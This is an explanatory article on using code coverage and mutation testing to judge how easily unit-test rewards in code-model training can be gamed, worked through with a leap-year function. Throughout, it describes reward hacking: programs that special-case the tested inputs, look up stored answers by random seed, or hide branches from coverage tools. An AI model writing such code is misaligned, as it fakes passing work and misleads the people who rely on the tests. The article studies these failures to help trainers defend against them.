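# Mutation testing and code coverage as measures of how gameable a unit-test reward is

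## Unit tests as a reward, and the wrong programs they accept

A unit test runs a piece of code on a chosen input and checks the result. Programmers write unit tests to find mistakes in their code, and developers of language models now also use them for training. The model writes a program, the tests run, and a pass earns a reward that makes similar programs more likely in future. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, call this kind of reinforcement learning (training by reward) a standard recipe for improving code models. However, some wrong programs also pass the tests, and training then makes the model more likely to write programs like them.

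Software engineers have long judged tests by code coverage, which is how much of a program the tests run, and mutation score, which is the fraction of deliberately broken copies of the program that the tests catch. They developed both measures for human programmers who were trying to write correct code. A model rewarded for every pass gets the reward even when the code that passes is wrong.

### A leap-year function and its four tests

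The smallest unit in Python's *unittest* library is the test case, which "checks for a specific response to a particular set of inputs", according to the library's documentation. A test suite is the whole set of tests that a program has to pass.

Take a function that receives a year and returns True if it is a leap year. Under the Gregorian rule, as the U.S. Naval Observatory's *Leap Years* page gives it, years divisible by 4 are leap years, except for century years not divisible by 400. So 1700, 1800 and 1900 had no leap day and 2000 had one, and every 400 years contain 97 leap years. In Python, where `%` gives the remainder of a division, the rule fits on one line:

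```python
def is_leap(y):
    return y % 4 == 0 and (y % 100 != 0 or y % 400 == 0)
```

A reference solution is a program that the testers take to be correct and use to check both the tests and other people's programs. When the task is to repair an existing codebase, many papers call it the gold patch.

The suite has four tests. The function must return True for 1996 (an ordinary leap year), False for 1999 (an ordinary year), False for 1900 (a century year) and True for 2000 (the exception to the century rule). A sensible programmer might well write no more tests than these. The table below shows how the reference solution and four wrong programs do on the suite, and how many errors each program makes over the 400 years from 1601 to 2000.

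| Program returns | 1996 | 1999 | 1900 | 2000 | Passes all four? | Years wrong, of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the reference rule | True | False | False | True | yes | 0 |
| `y in (1996, 2000)` | True | False | False | True | yes | 95 |
| `y % 4 == 0 and y != 1900` | True | False | False | True | yes | 2 |
| `y % 4 == 0` | True | False | True | True | no | 3 |
| `False`, always | False | False | False | False | no | 97 |

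The program `y in (1996, 2000)` is a lookup that returns True for the two tested leap years and False for everything else, so it misses 95 of the 97 leap years. Writing code that recognizes the tested inputs without solving the task is called special-casing. The program `y % 4 == 0 and y != 1900` combines a good part of the real rule with a patch for the one century in the suite that needs it, and it is wrong only on 1700 and 1800. Both programs pass the suite, as the reference does. The plain rule `y % 4 == 0` fails, even though it makes only 3 errors in 400 years, compared with the lookup's 95.

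Some researchers classify such programs by how they came to pass. *SimHack* (2026) includes a training set-up in which the check runs only the examples printed in the problem statement. It classes a solution that hard-codes those examples as a hack, and a partly correct algorithm that happens to fit them as "other". Under that scheme the lookup is clearly a hack, while `y != 1900` falls somewhere between the two classes. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, similarly distinguishes wrong passes that arise passively from gaps in the tests from "reward hacking", where the model actively exploits leaked information. The distinction matters for understanding the model, but the reward is 1 in both cases. A program can also get the reward by altering the test machinery, for instance by rewriting the test files, but coverage and mutation score are relevant only to wrong programs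 that pass without such tampering.

A test on 1800 would catch `y % 4 == 0 and y != 1900`, and a test on another leap year, such as 2004, would catch the lookup. But adding tests can't rule out every wrong program in general, because most programs must handle far more inputs than anyone can try. Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, gives the example of a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers. Testing all 2^54 possible pairs, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. Hardware that checked a billion pairs a second would now finish in about seven months, but it would need some 10^22 years for two 64-bit integers. A tester can therefore only sample the inputs, and so, as Dijkstra remarked, testing can show that bugs are present but never that they are absent.

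*Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* discusses an exception to the remark, which is that a tester can try every possible input if a function has few of them. Someone could run the leap-year function on every year from 1601 to 2000 and find out whether it is correct for those years. But a program that only looks up the year in a list of the 97 leap years in that range would also pass, and it would give the wrong answer for 2004.

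Dijkstra concluded that testers should take a program's internal structure into account rather than treat it as a black box. He had proofs of correctness in mind. Coverage and mutation score are a more modest use of the same idea, since both depend on the program's text as well as its inputs and outputs.

### What a pass does during training

The policy is the model under training, seen as a probability distribution over the programs it may write. Given the request for a leap-year function, it will produce the correct rule with some probability, the lookup with some other and perhaps tiny probability, and so on through every program it could write. The trainer samples programs from the policy, runs the suite on each, and adjusts the model's parameters so that programs with a high reward become more likely. Li and colleagues write the quantity that training tries to raise as

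J(θ) = E[R(x, p)],

the average reward over problems x and programs p, where the policy with parameters θ draws p for the problem x. (They write y for the program; p avoids a clash with the year.) The unit-test reward sets R(x, p) to 1 if p passes every test for x and to 0 otherwise. Correctness appears nowhere in the formula except by way of the tests.

One of the two training algorithms they used, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), reinforces a wrong program that passes the tests as strongly as a correct one. GRPO samples a group of programs for the same problem, 16 in their experiments. It scores each program by subtracting the group's mean reward from the program's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 4 of 16 leap-year programs pass, three correct ones and the lookup. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so every passing program, including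 the lookup, scores +1.73 and every failing one scores −0.58.

Now suppose the problem is harder and only one program in the group passes, by special-casing. Its score is +3.87, more than twice as high, because the other fifteen fail. A gap in the tests can therefore do most harm on problems that the policy cannot yet solve, where the group contains no correct programs. Li and colleagues sampled 16 programs for each of 64 problems at each of 768 updates, or 786,432 programs in a single run, far more than anyone could read.

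The all-or-nothing reward remains the usual choice, but an alternative gives partial credit for each test passed. On the leap-year suite, the function that always returns False would then earn 0.5 and the plain `y % 4 == 0` would earn 0.75, while the two wrong programs that pass every test would still earn the full 1. Li and colleagues compared this pass-rate reward with the all-or-nothing reward on three base models and found no reliable gain. With Qwen3-4B, a small open model, a single attempt at a held-out problem succeeded 46.4% of the time after all-or-nothing training and 44.2% after pass-rate training. They suggest that the share of tests passed is a poor guide to how close a program is to being correct, and that it can favour programs fitted to the tests over nearly correct ones.

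*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out that a gap in a task's tests persists, so the same wrong program earns the reward every time the policy writes it. Random errors would matter less, since a program that passed once by luck would fail the next time. The errors from these gaps also go in only one direction, towards rewarding wrong code. Thin suites are not rare. MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises that the same paper uses for training, has about three tests per task, fewer than the leap-year function has here. A later project, MBPP+, generated roughly a hundred for each task.

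Hiding the tests from the model does not stop it from learning to exploit them either. In the threat model of *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), the policy cannot see the checker's source code and needs only repeated feedback from the reward. This is plausible for a leap-year function, since 1900 is the textbook exception and a policy that tried `y != 1900` once would learn that it is rewarded.

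Such programs appear in real training data. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined code changes used to fine-tune SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model. The model's developers had kept each change because it made the task's tests pass. One wrong change special-cased the exact path that the test checks. Another recognized the test's random seeds and returned answers from a stored table, a more elaborate version of the leap-year lookup. A third was a registry that loaded only 400 of 589 lexers (components that split source text into tokens). This is closer to `y != 1900`, because it does much of the required work and the tests didn't check the rest.

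### Errors in both directions

A wrong accept is an incorrect program that passes the suite, and a false rejection is a correct program that fails it. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* uses A(c) for whether the checker accepts a program c and T(c) for whether c is truly correct, so a wrong accept has A(c) true and T(c) false. The wrong-accept rate is the fraction of incorrect programs that pass. In the leap-year table, two of the four wrong programs pass, a rate of 50%, but that figure reflects the choice of programs as much as it reflects the tests. A wrong-accept rate is therefore meaningful only with a stated source of wrong programs.

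No procedure computes T(c) for programs in general, so researchers compare c with the reference solution on more inputs than the suite contains. The reference is sometimes wrong. Rajan found 15 cases in which the model's change followed the written task more closely than the reference patch did.

Many of the measurements in this field come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task is a real issue (a bug report or a request), which the model has to resolve by editing the project's code without seeing the tests. The result is then graded on the project's own tests, both those that the human fix turned from failing to passing and those that passed before and must still pass.

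SWE-bench Verified's designers worried mainly about tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 professional developers screened 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench and flagged 61.1% for tests that might unfairly fail a valid solution. The filtering left 500 tasks but did not remove the problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers audited 138 of the 500 and found material faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of those audited. OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve the audited tasks consistently, so the rate for the whole set is probably lower. One faulty task, from the code checker pylint, has tests that import a function named `get_annotation`. The task description never mentions that name, so a correct fix that uses a different one fails at the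 import.

OpenAI has since stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, partly for this reason and partly because every frontier model it tested could reproduce some of the fixes or task texts from memory. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were also broken.

Both errors harm training. As the Qwen Team observes, a false rejection penalizes correct code and a wrong accept reinforces incorrect code. The usual sanity check on a task doesn't reliably catch either error. In the Qwen pipeline, the tests must fail on the broken repository and pass once the human fix is in place, which proves only that they can tell one wrong program from one right one. The leap-year suite would pass this check if the always-False function were the broken code.

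A trainer would like to know how many other wrong programs the tests accept. Before anyone commits computing power to training, Rajan writes, "curators need one number", the fraction of tasks that reward an incorrect solution. Rajan estimates it by having a strong model attack the tests, so the estimate depends on the attacker. Coverage and mutation score need only the tests and a reference solution, which are available before the policy generates any code. Can either measure predict how much wrong code the tests will reward?

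## Code coverage: what the tests execute

Passing a test suite would prove a program correct if the tests were thorough enough. In *Toward a theory of test data selection*, Goodenough and Gerhart (1975) tried to define "thorough enough" and to determine when a test meets that standard. Their work centers on the adequacy criterion, a rule for deciding when a suite has tested a program enough, such as requiring the tests to run every line.

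They wanted a criterion to be both reliable and valid. It is reliable for a program if the program either passes every suite that meets the criterion or fails every one. It is valid if, whenever the program has an error, at least one suite that meets the criterion exposes it. If a criterion has both properties, passing one suite that meets it proves the program correct. A faulty program would fail at least one such suite because the criterion is valid, and would therefore fail all of them because it is reliable.

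A suite of 1996 and 1999 and a suite of 2004 and 1999 both meet the criterion "at least one leap year and one ordinary year", but the lookup `y in (1996, 2000)` passes the first and fails the second. The criterion is therefore valid for this program but not reliable. No computable criterion has both properties for all programs, according to the survey *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997), so researchers turned to approximations.

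Zhu and colleagues write a criterion as a function C(p, s, t) of a program p, its specification s and a test set t. C can be a stopping rule, which is true when testing may stop and false otherwise, or a measurement between 0 and 1, such as the fraction of lines run. In ordinary testing, p is the program that might be wrong, but when a trainer checks a reward in advance, p is the reference solution.

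### From statement coverage to MC/DC

Code coverage measures how much of a program the tests execute, and it comes in several forms. Statement coverage, which most tools report as line coverage, is the share of executable statements that the tests run. Branch coverage is the share of the program's possible jumps that the tests take, so a full score requires every `if` to come out both true and false. A condition is a single true-or-false part of an expression, such as `y % 4 == 0`, and a decision is the whole expression. Full condition coverage requires each condition to be true at least once and false at least once.

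Condition coverage and decision coverage are weak even together. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), a NASA guide for aviation software, uses the decision `A or B` as an example. A test with both conditions true and a test with both false cover both values of each condition and of the decision. But these two tests would give the same results if the programmer had mistakenly written `A`, `B`, or `A and B`.

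Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) closes this gap. *Applicability of modified condition/decision coverage to software testing* (Chilenski and Miller, 1994) defines it as requiring tests to show that each condition independently affects the decision's outcome. In the simplest case, the tester finds, for each condition, two tests that differ only in that condition and give different outcomes. For `A or B`, the three tests true-false, false-true and false-false suffice.

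When Hayhurst and colleagues wrote, developers usually won US approval for airborne software by following DO-178B, a guidance document that calls for MC/DC only at level A, the most critical class. One reason for choosing MC/DC over the stricter multiple condition coverage is that it needs fewer tests. Multiple condition coverage requires every combination of condition values, which takes 2^n tests for n independent conditions, while MC/DC can take as few as n + 1. Among some 20,000 logical expressions from five airborne systems, two had 36 conditions or more. With 36 conditions, running every combination at 100 tests a second would take about 22 years, while MC/DC needs as few as 37 tests.

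The leap-year rule has three conditions, and the four tests give them these values:

| Year | `y % 4 == 0` | `y % 100 != 0` | `y % 400 == 0` | Leap year? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | True | True | False | True |
| 1999 | False | True | False | False |
| 1900 | True | False | False | False |
| 2000 | True | False | True | True |

The years 1996 and 1999 differ only in the first condition, and the answer changes. In the same way, 1996 and 1900 isolate the second condition, and 1900 and 2000 isolate the third. So the suite satisfies MC/DC with the minimum of four tests. It also satisfies multiple condition coverage for every combination that can occur. Three conditions have eight possible combinations in general, but a year divisible by 400 is always divisible by 100, and a year divisible by 100 is always divisible by 4, so only the four rows in the table can occur.

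The two-year lookup still passes. The criterion sorts the years into four groups according to how the reference treats them, and requires one year from each group. 1996 and 2004 are in the same group because the reference's conditions come out the same way for both, so either one satisfies the criterion for that group. The lookup treats the two years differently, but the criterion does not require a test for that difference. Goodenough and Gerhart had already shown by example that testing every statement, predicate or path does not usually make a test reliable.

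MC/DC still catches a wrong solution that branch coverage misses. Tests for 1996 and 1999 achieve full branch coverage, but the incorrect leap-year rule `y % 4 == 0` passes both. MC/DC also requires a test for a year like 1900, and the rule fails that test.

Everyday tools apply much weaker criteria than MC/DC. The widely used Python tool coverage.py counts a branch only where one line can jump to more than one next line (*Branch coverage measurement*). The leap-year rule is on a single line, so one test on 1996 gives 100% line coverage and leaves no branch uncovered. Batchelder (2007), in *Flaws in coverage measurement*, gives the example of a condition whose second half divides by zero. Tests on 0 and 2 reach full statement coverage without evaluating that half.

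### Tests that run code without checking it

Suppose the leap-year suite called the function on the four years but never checked the answers. A tool would still report full MC/DC coverage, because MC/DC counts only which values the conditions take. Any function that doesn't crash would now pass, including the one that always returns False. Zhu and colleagues note that testers have to check outputs against the specification, but the measurement of adequacy does not depend on the result of that check.

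The avionics guidance avoids this by defining code as "exercised" only if tests have run it and someone has compared its behaviour with the requirement behind it. Coverage tools don't require that comparison.

Tests that check too little are more common than tests that check nothing. Batchelder gives the example of a sorting function that only reverses its input. Its tests check that the result is a list, has five elements and starts with 1. Given the list 4, 2, 5, 3, 1, the function returns 1, 3, 5, 2, 4. The tests pass and every line runs, even though the output isn't sorted.

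In *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored*, Leith (2026) measured how often a test passes even though the code it runs contains a fault. The tests came from Django and pandas, two large open-source projects with mostly human-written tests, and from a smaller tool that the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote. Leith planted small faults in the code that each test was estimated to run, then ran that test alone. The tests caught 50% of the faults in Django and 46% in each of the other two. Some of the missed faults are not a problem, since a test may run code that it was never meant to check, and another test in the suite may catch the fault.

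Leith also undid real bug fixes to see whether the accompanying tests would fail, and 964 of 998 did. When a test kept passing, it had usually run the changed code, but its assertion (the line that compares the result with an expected value) was too loose to distinguish the old behaviour from the new.

### Code that is missing

Coverage tools report only on existing lines, so they can't detect missing code. Google's *Understanding Your Coverage Data* (2008) describes a function call that can return three values: fatal error, recoverable error and success. The calling code handles the fatal error but wrongly treats the recoverable error as success. Tests for the fatal error and for success reach 100% coverage. A test for the recoverable error would expose the bug but wouldn't increase coverage, so it looks redundant.

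The leap-year version of this mistake is to forget the 400-year exception and write `y % 4 == 0 and y % 100 != 0`. The tests on 1996, 1999 and 1900 all pass and give this program full MC/DC. Only a year divisible by 400, such as 2000, exposes the error, but 2000 adds no coverage beyond 1900 because both years make the first condition true and the second false.

This matters even to a trainer who takes the reference as correct, because if the reference omits part of the task, tests chosen to cover it will omit the same part. Rajan found reference patches that stray from the written task, which suggests that this happens. Hayhurst and colleagues also quote a warning that people who derive tests from code naturally take the code's actual output as the expected one. Someone who did that with the faulty leap-year rule would write a test requiring False for 2000, and the suite would then reject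 every correct program while still having complete coverage.

Coverage also doesn't show errors caused by code missing from a submission. Rajan's incomplete lexer registry, for instance, has no lines for the lexers it fails to load, so no unexecuted line shows the omission.

### The policy submits a different program

Coverage depends on how the code is written as well as on the tests, so the same tests can achieve different coverage on two programs that behave identically. Hayhurst and colleagues describe aircraft software that sets one flag if exactly one of two generators fails and another if both fail. Three tests (both failed, only the first failed, only the second failed) achieve MC/DC when the code computes the first flag with an exclusive-or. If the programmer writes the same flag as "either has failed, and not both", those three tests no longer achieve it, and the tester needs a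 fourth with both generators working.

A figure computed on the reference therefore doesn't carry over to a correct submission, and still less to a wrong one. Consider a policy that submits this:

```python
def is_leap(y):
    if y < 1900:
        return y % 4 == 0
    return y % 4 == 0 and (y % 100 != 0 or y % 400 == 0)
```

It passes all four tests but is wrong on 1700 and 1800. The suite reaches full MC/DC on the reference without needing a test for any year before 1900, because the reference has no branch for those years.

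The obvious fix is to measure coverage on the submission too, which works in this case. Coverage shows that the tests never run the first `return`, and comparing the submission's answer with the reference's for a year that reaches it, such as 1800, reveals the mistake.

It doesn't work on `y % 4 == 0 and y != 1900`, which makes the same two errors between 1601 and 2000. Here 1996 and 1999 isolate the first condition, and 1996 and 1900 isolate the second, so this wrong program has full MC/DC. The lookup reaches full MC/DC even more easily, because it has one line and one condition, which is true for 1996 and false for 1999. Batchelder points out that statement coverage can't measure which entries of a data table a program used. A tool that measured this wouldn't expose the lookup either, because its table has two entries and the tests use both.

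We should expect this from special-casing, since a program fitted to the tests contains little besides what the tests run. A correct program can easily score lower. For example, a leap-year function that raises an error for negative years contains a line that none of the four tests reach. If the trainer rewarded only submissions with full coverage, the lookup would earn the reward but the careful program would not. The policy would also gain by putting its branches on one line, where coverage.py doesn't count them.

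### Unexecuted code as a warning

The avionics engineers looked at coverage of the submitted code itself to find functions that nobody had asked for, because tests written from the requirements might never trigger them.

Hayhurst and colleagues give an example in which measuring coverage exposes an error that the tests miss. The requirement is `A and (B xor C)`, where `xor` means that exactly one of the two is true, but the programmer types `B and (B xor C)` by mistake. Four tests written from the requirement all pass on the wrong code. They would give the correct code full MC/DC, but on the wrong code they leave the `xor` insufficiently tested. No test could fill the gap, because it would need B to be false, which makes the whole expression false whatever the `xor` produces. An engineer who goes back to the requirement to write the missing test should notice the typo.

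That was an honest mistake, and its author had no incentive to make the coverage look complete. For a policy under training, a warning about an unexecuted branch identifies code that the reward didn't check, which may be a harmless safeguard or a wrong answer for half the inputs. The absence of a warning doesn't show that a submission is correct, because the lookup can also have no unexecuted branches. Coverage is probably most useful if the trainer keeps it out of the reward and uses it to choose which passing programs to read or which inputs to add to the suite. Measuring it takes little extra compute, because the tests have to run on every submission anyway.

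### When every suite reaches full coverage

Coverage might still help rank suites, so that tasks with higher coverage count as safer to train on. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (Al-Ahmad, Harshvardhan and colleagues, 2026) provides data on this. Ten configurations of models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic wrote tests for 100 Python classes, using four different prompts and with access to the source code. Of the resulting 4,000 suites, 2,099 ran to completion.

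Among those suites, median line coverage was 100% for every combination of model and prompt, and mean line coverage was above 95% for 39 of the 40 combinations. Mutation score varied more, with means between 84.3% and 96.2%. Across the suites, mutation score correlated with line coverage at r = 0.11 and with branch coverage at r = 0.10. Line coverage therefore accounts for about 1% of the variation in mutation score (r² ≈ 0.01).

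Al-Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation is low partly because coverage was near its ceiling and hardly varied. The one combination whose mean line coverage was clearly below the ceiling, at 89.3%, also had the lowest mean mutation score, so coverage may well separate poor suites from decent ones. Batchelder takes a similar view, that a coverage report below 100% shows which lines need tests but gives no further guidance at 100%. Al-Ahmad and colleagues' experiment did not test whether coverage predicts the detection of real bugs.

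Trainers are likely to be working with test suites at full line coverage, because current models readily write suites that run every line of a reference solution they can read. Ranking tasks by line coverage would therefore produce mostly ties, even though the tied suites differ in how many broken copies of the solution they catch.

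## Mutation score: how many broken copies the tests catch

Mutation testing directly measures how well a suite catches mistakes. The tester makes many copies of the program, each with a small deliberate error, and counts how many the tests reject. The classic reason for using small errors, given in *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978), is that tests that uncover simple errors often uncover much more complex ones too.

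The tester starts with a program that passes the suite and is presumed correct. For a unit-test reward, this is the reference solution. The next step is to choose mutation operators, which are rules for changing code, such as "replace `and` with `or`". Applying each rule wherever it fits gives a set of mutants, each of which differs from the reference in one place. The tester then runs the suite on every mutant. A mutant that fails at least one test counts as killed, and a mutant that passes them all survives. Some mutants behave exactly like the original on every input. No test can kill these equivalent mutants, so the tester sets them aside and computes

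mutation score = killed mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants).

The mutation score depends on the operators used to make the broken copies. *Selecting Fault Revealing Mutants* (Titcheu Chekam, Papadakis and colleagues, 2018) describes the most popular set, whose five operators change comparisons, logical connectives, arithmetic, unary operators such as negation, and absolute values. Google uses four of these but replaces the absolute-value operator with one that deletes statements. Most of Google's absolute-value mutants applied to times and counts, which are never negative, and developers had no use for them.

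### Seventeen broken leap-year functions

The reference returns `A and (B or C)`, where A is `y % 4 == 0`, B is `y % 100 != 0` and C is `y % 400 == 0`. Five simple mutation operators give 17 mutants. The table shows which of the four tests (1996, 1999, 1900 and 2000) fail on each mutant.

| Kind of change | Mutant | Tests that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Clause deleted | `B or C` | 1999 |
| | `A` | 1900 |
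| | `A and C` | 1996 |
| | `A and B` | 2000 |
| Comparison flipped | `y % 4 != 0` in place of A | 1996, 1999, 2000 |
| | `y % 100 == 0` in place of B | 1996, 1900 |
| | `y % 400 != 0` in place of C | 1900, 2000 |
| `and`/`or` swapped | `A or (B or C)` | 1999, 1900 |
| | `A and (B and C)` | 1996, 2000 |
| Constant shifted by one | 4 becomes 3 | 1996, 2000 |
| | 4 becomes 5 | 1996 |
| | 100 becomes 99 | 1900 |
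| | 100 becomes 101 | 1900 |
| | 400 becomes 399 | 2000 |
| | 400 becomes 401 | 2000 |
| Constant returned | `True` | 1999, 1900 |
| | `False` | 1996, 2000 |

Every row has at least one failing test, so the suite kills all 17 mutants and its mutation score is 100%. For example, the mutant `A` returns True for 1900, which is 4 × 475, but the test expects False. The mutant `A and C` returns False for 1996, which leaves a remainder of 396 when divided by 400, but the test expects True. The mutant that replaces 100 with 99 gets a remainder of 19 for 1900, so it treats 1900 like any other year divisible by 4 and returns True.

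Mutation score distinguishes test suites that have the same coverage. A single test on 1996 covers every line of the reference but kills only 7 of the 17 mutants. Tests on 1996 and 1999 together reach full branch coverage and kill 10.

A test suite with full MC/DC can still leave a mutant alive. Suppose the tester had picked 2020 instead of 1996. The three conditions take the same values for both years, so the suite still satisfies MC/DC. But the mutant with 5 in place of 4 now passes every test, because 2020 and 2000 are both multiples of 5. That mutant is wrong on 140 of the 400 years from 1601 to 2000. If the tester sees it in the list of survivors, they know to add a test for a leap year that is not a multiple of 5.

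### What it takes to kill a mutant

A test kills a mutant only if it reaches the changed code, the change alters the program's state, and that alteration carries through to something the test checks.

The mutant with 401 in place of 400 shows each step. A is false on 1999 and B is true on 1996, so Python stops before the changed number in both tests. The test on 1900 reaches it, and the remainder becomes 296 instead of 300. The state has changed, but neither remainder is zero, so the comparison is still False and the answer stays the same. On 2000 the remainder is 396 instead of 0, so the comparison changes from True to False, the function returns False, and the test fails.

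If the tests called the function without checking its answers, the third condition would never hold, and the tests would kill none of the 17 mutants, even with full MC/DC. *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (Petrović, Ivanković et al., 2021) describes a similar case at Google. A function copied stored data into a new buffer and returned it, but its tests never checked what it returned. They would still have passed if the line that copied the data had been deleted.

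Weak mutation, a variant that takes less computation, requires only that a test run the changed code and that the change alter the program's state. The test on 1900 kills the 401 mutant under weak mutation because the remainder is different. Assessing a reward requires the ordinary, strong version, because a wrong program earns the reward unless a test fails.

### A perfect score and a wrong program that passes

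The lookup `y in (1996, 2000)` still passes all four tests, and so does `y % 4 == 0 and y != 1900`. Neither program is one of the 17 mutants, so neither affects the mutation score. A suite with a mutation score of 100% can therefore reward a program like the lookup, which gets 95 of 97 leap years wrong.

Higher-order mutation, which makes several changes in one copy, does not produce the lookup either, because no series of the 17 changes creates a list of years. The changes can form at most 136 pairs, as well as larger combinations. Every combination that shifts each number at most once fails at least one of the four tests.

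The missing program can also be very close to the reference. Changing 400 to 200 gives

```python
def is_leap(y):
    return y % 4 == 0 and (y % 100 != 0 or y % 200 == 0)
```

which passes all four tests and is wrong on 1800. This is one changed number, just like six of the 17 mutants, but the operator only shifts numbers by one. A tester who added this mutant would see a score of 17 out of 18.

The mutation score is the share of wrong programs generated by the chosen mutation operators that the test suite rejects. One minus the score is the wrong-accept rate for those programs. That rate may not hold for the policy's wrong programs, which can include lookup tables of expected outputs.

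### Mutants that no test can kill

Replacing `y % 4 == 0` with `y % 4 <= 0` gives an equivalent mutant. In Python, the remainder after dividing a whole number by 4 is always 0, 1, 2 or 3, so the two conditions always agree. If a tester added this mutant to the 17 without noticing that it was equivalent, the score would drop to 17 out of 18, or 94%, and no further test could raise it. Google's system has a rule against a nearly identical mutant that checks whether a collection's size is at most zero instead of equal to zero.

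Whether a mutant is equivalent can depend on the language. In Java, `-1 % 4` is −1, so the same mutant would treat the year −1 as a leap year while the original would not. That counts as a difference only if the task allows negative years.

Other equivalent mutants are harder to recognize. Replacing 100 with 25 in the leap-year rule leaves the program correct for every year, even though it looks like a serious error. Python evaluates that condition only for years divisible by 4, and such a year is divisible by 25 exactly when it is divisible by 100. A tester can confirm that the two versions are equivalent by running both on 400 consecutive years, since their results repeat with that period, but most functions have no such shortcut.

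No procedure can identify equivalent mutants in general. Suppose a function contains the lines `if False: run(q)` and then `return 0`, where `q` is an arbitrary program that has no effect on the result. An operator changes `False` to `True`, so the mutant runs `q` first. The mutant returns 0, and is equivalent to the original, if and only if `q` eventually stops. A procedure that recognized every equivalent mutant would therefore also determine whether any given program stops, and Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

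In practice, the tester has to estimate how many mutants are equivalent. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (Shu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites published estimates ranging from 4% to 39%. The study compared 13 language models with older detection methods on 3,302 Java and 1,088 C pairs of original and mutant code. The best models detected equivalence more accurately than the older methods, and models fine-tuned on labelled examples did better than models that were only prompted.

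Any detector still makes mistakes. Counting an equivalent mutant as a survivor makes the tests look weaker than they are, and dismissing a real survivor as equivalent makes them look stronger. The mutants with `<= 0` and 200 both survive the leap-year suite, and a tool would list them the same way, so someone has to work out that the first is harmless and the second is a wrong accept.

### Redundant mutants and the choice of denominator

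Many of the 17 mutants are redundant. Only the test on 1996 kills `A and C`, and that test also kills the mutant that always returns False, so the second mutant adds no information. Testing researchers say that the first mutant subsumes the second, meaning that any of the four tests that kills the first also kills the second. Applying this to the whole table leaves four groups, one for each test, and the four clause deletions can stand for all 17 mutants.

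*Cerebro* (2021) defines subsuming mutants as the smallest subset of mutants such that killing them all guarantees that every other killable mutant is killed too. The subsuming mutation score counts only these. A suite that tests only 2000 kills 8 of the 17 mutants, or 47%, but only one of the four subsuming mutants, or 25%. The higher figure mostly reflects easy mutants that several tests would have killed. *Assessing and Improving the Mutation Testing Practice of PIT* (2016), a study of a Java mutation tool, also reports that only a very small fraction of mutants contribute to the testing process, which inflates the score.

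The grouping depends on the set of tests. A test on 2020 kills `A and C` but not the mutant with 5 in place of 4. If the tester added 2020 to the four tests, killing `A and C` would no longer guarantee killing the mutant with 5, which would then replace `A and C` among the four subsuming mutants.

Adding operators also changes the score without changing the tests. *Less is more*, a blog post from the makers of PIT, warns that enabling more operators can raise the score, and advises against tracking a codebase's score at all. On the leap-year function, a suite that tests 1996 and 1999 kills 10 of the 17 mutants, and a suite that tests only 2000 kills 8. Shifting each of the three zeros in the rule up and down by one adds six mutants, and each suite then kills 12 of the 23, so the first suite's score falls from 59% to 52% and the second's rises from 47% to 52%. The full suite of four tests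 kills all 23, and the lookup still passes all four tests.

Mutants in code that the tests never run always survive, so many tools save time by not creating them. A raw score divides the killed mutants by all non-equivalent mutants, while a normalized score divides by only those in covered code. If a program has 100 non-equivalent mutants, 60 of them in covered code, and the suite kills 57, the raw score is 57% and the normalized score is 95%. The raw score is the relevant one for a reward, because a submission can be wrong in the untested code and still pass. The normalized score complements coverage by measuring how well the tests check the code they run.

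### Mutation testing at Google and Meta

Petrović and colleagues explain that Google does not compute a mutation score for its code. The company had about two billion lines of code and ran more than 500 million tests a day, so mutating everything would have taken too much computation, and developers could not have told from a single percentage what to do next. Google instead creates at most one mutant per line, and only in lines that a developer has just changed and that tests already cover. The developer and reviewers then see some of the surviving mutants during code review.

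Developers initially judged only 15% of the reported mutants helpful. One unhelpful mutant changed the starting capacity of a list from 64 to 16. A test could detect that change, but nobody would want to maintain the test. Google wrote rules to skip such code, including logging, timeouts and configuration settings, and the share of helpful mutants rose to 89%.

At Google, 12.5% of nearly 17 million mutants survived. That figure is closer to a normalized score than a raw one, because Google had left out code that no test ran and filtered out many mutants that would have survived. *Please fix this mutant* (Fraser, Ivanković and Just, 2023) studied 78,000 mutants in 633 proposed code changes and found that developers resolved 38% of them, and 60% of the helpful ones, by changing the code or adding tests.

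The computing burden Google faced mostly disappears for the small tasks used in training. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (Kiele, Saad and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Python tool mutmut took under two hours to create and run 2,841 mutants for the 164 problems of HumanEval, a standard set of coding exercises. A trainer needs to do this only once for each suite, before training starts. Tasks drawn from large codebases would take more computing time, because each mutant may require a long test run.

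Meta has moved from fixed operators to mutants written by language models. Its paper *LLMs Are the Key to Mutation Testing and Better Compliance* (2025) argues that rule-based tools produce too many mutants, many of which look nothing like mistakes a developer would make. *What It Would Take to Use Mutation Testing in Industry* (2020) describes an earlier step at Meta, where researchers learned the operators semi-automatically instead of writing them all by hand.

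*Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes the newer system, ACH. A model receives a piece of an app's code, its existing tests and an example of a past privacy bug, and plants a similar bug in the code. Across 10,795 classes (units of code), this produced 9,095 mutants that compiled and passed the existing tests. The system then wrote 571 tests that each killed a mutant the existing tests had missed.

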